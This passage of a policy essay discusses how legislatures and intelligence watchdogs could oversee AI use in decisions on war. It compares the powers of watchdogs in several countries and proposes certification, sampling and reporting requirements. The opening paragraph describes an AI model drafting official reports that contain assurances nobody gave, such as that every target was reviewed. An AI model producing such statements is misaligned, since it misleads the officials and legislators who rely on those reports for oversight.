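Officials use reports to explain their actions to legislators, and a report drafted by an AI model can contain assurances that nobody in the department has given. When an official writes that commanders reviewed every target, someone has at least had to consider whether this is true. A model can produce the same sentence because such reports usually contain it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a named official to certify the important factual statements in each report, whoever or whatever drafted them.

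### Watchdogs in other countries

Some countries have permanent watchdogs with stronger access than legislators have. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security is an independent official who can require intelligence agencies to produce documents and their staff to answer questions under oath. The office has reported on the agencies' use of AI. In another brief in Erskine's collection, Sarah Logan writes that the office found many agencies proactive in setting up AI governance boards and aware that training data can be biased.

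Logan wants agencies to discuss accuracy as well as ethics. A board can approve a model as fair and lawful even though the model contains little information about a particular navy. Logan also points out that agencies can't easily examine the data behind models they buy, which limits what any inspector can obtain from the agencies.

The table compares Australia's watchdog with others. The laws governing these watchdogs don't mention prompts, so the column on prompts and logs is an inference from the watchdogs' general powers.

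| Body | What it can demand | Prompts and logs | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, unless the White House successfully resists | In principle, but presidents can claim privilege |
| Pentagon inspector general | Department records and contractors' documents | Yes, for the department and its contractors | No |
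| Australia's inspector-general | Documents and sworn answers from intelligence agencies | Yes, if an agency holds them | Only as far as an inquiry into an agency requires |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Information from the agencies, unless a minister refuses | Only if ministers allow it | No |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Departments' information, except cabinet confidences | Yes, outside cabinet papers | Very little, because of the same exception |
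| The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services | Direct access to the services' systems | Yes, if the services hold them | No |

The Dutch committee is probably best placed to find an analyst's conversation with a chatbot, because it can search the intelligence services' systems itself. Canada's watchdog could lose access to an AI-written assessment when an official put it into a paper for the cabinet, which is when the assessment would begin to influence a decision on war.

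None of these watchdogs routinely supervises a head of government, and some depend on one. Britain's committee must send its reports to the prime minister before publication. It sent Boris Johnson a report on Russia in October 2019, and he didn't clear it for release before that December's election. The public saw it in July 2020. In the Netherlands, it took a special committee to examine ministers' support for the invasion of Iraq. The committee found in 2010 that the ministers had used intelligence selectively.

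### More to inspect than a closed meeting

Closed meetings, like AI systems, are opaque to overseers. If agencies kept complete logs of their AI use, overseers might have more to inspect than ever before.

Inspectors can check written reports at random, which they cannot do with conversations in corridors. The case for random checks is most convincing for agencies that produce thousands of assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an agency's reports contain an AI-generated claim with no source. An inspector who checked 300 reports at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300), without needing a leak or a complaint. The inspector could then trace the claim back to the prompt and see who had approved it.

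Sampling is much less useful for a head of government, who makes few decisions on war and whose office may hold the only log. Committee members may also struggle to understand the material. Patel asks whether legislators would need inventories, case studies or simulations to understand AI systems, and whether they and their staff have the expertise to evaluate them.

Deeks proposes a law, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI and Congress to receive reports. In February 2026, Common Cause (2026) and two other campaign groups asked Congress to require regular reports on the AI in classified systems and the rules for its use. Patel objects that notification laws rely on actions being separate and identifiable, whereas a battlefield system may run continuously.

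That objection is weaker for decisions to use force. A decision to attack another country is a separate action, and the War Powers Resolution already requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Congress could also require the president to state in that report whether a model contributed to the assessment behind the decision, and to give the intelligence committees the relevant logs. The White House might claim privilege over the president's own questions, but its staff would still have to ask each agency where its advice came from to complete the report truthfully.
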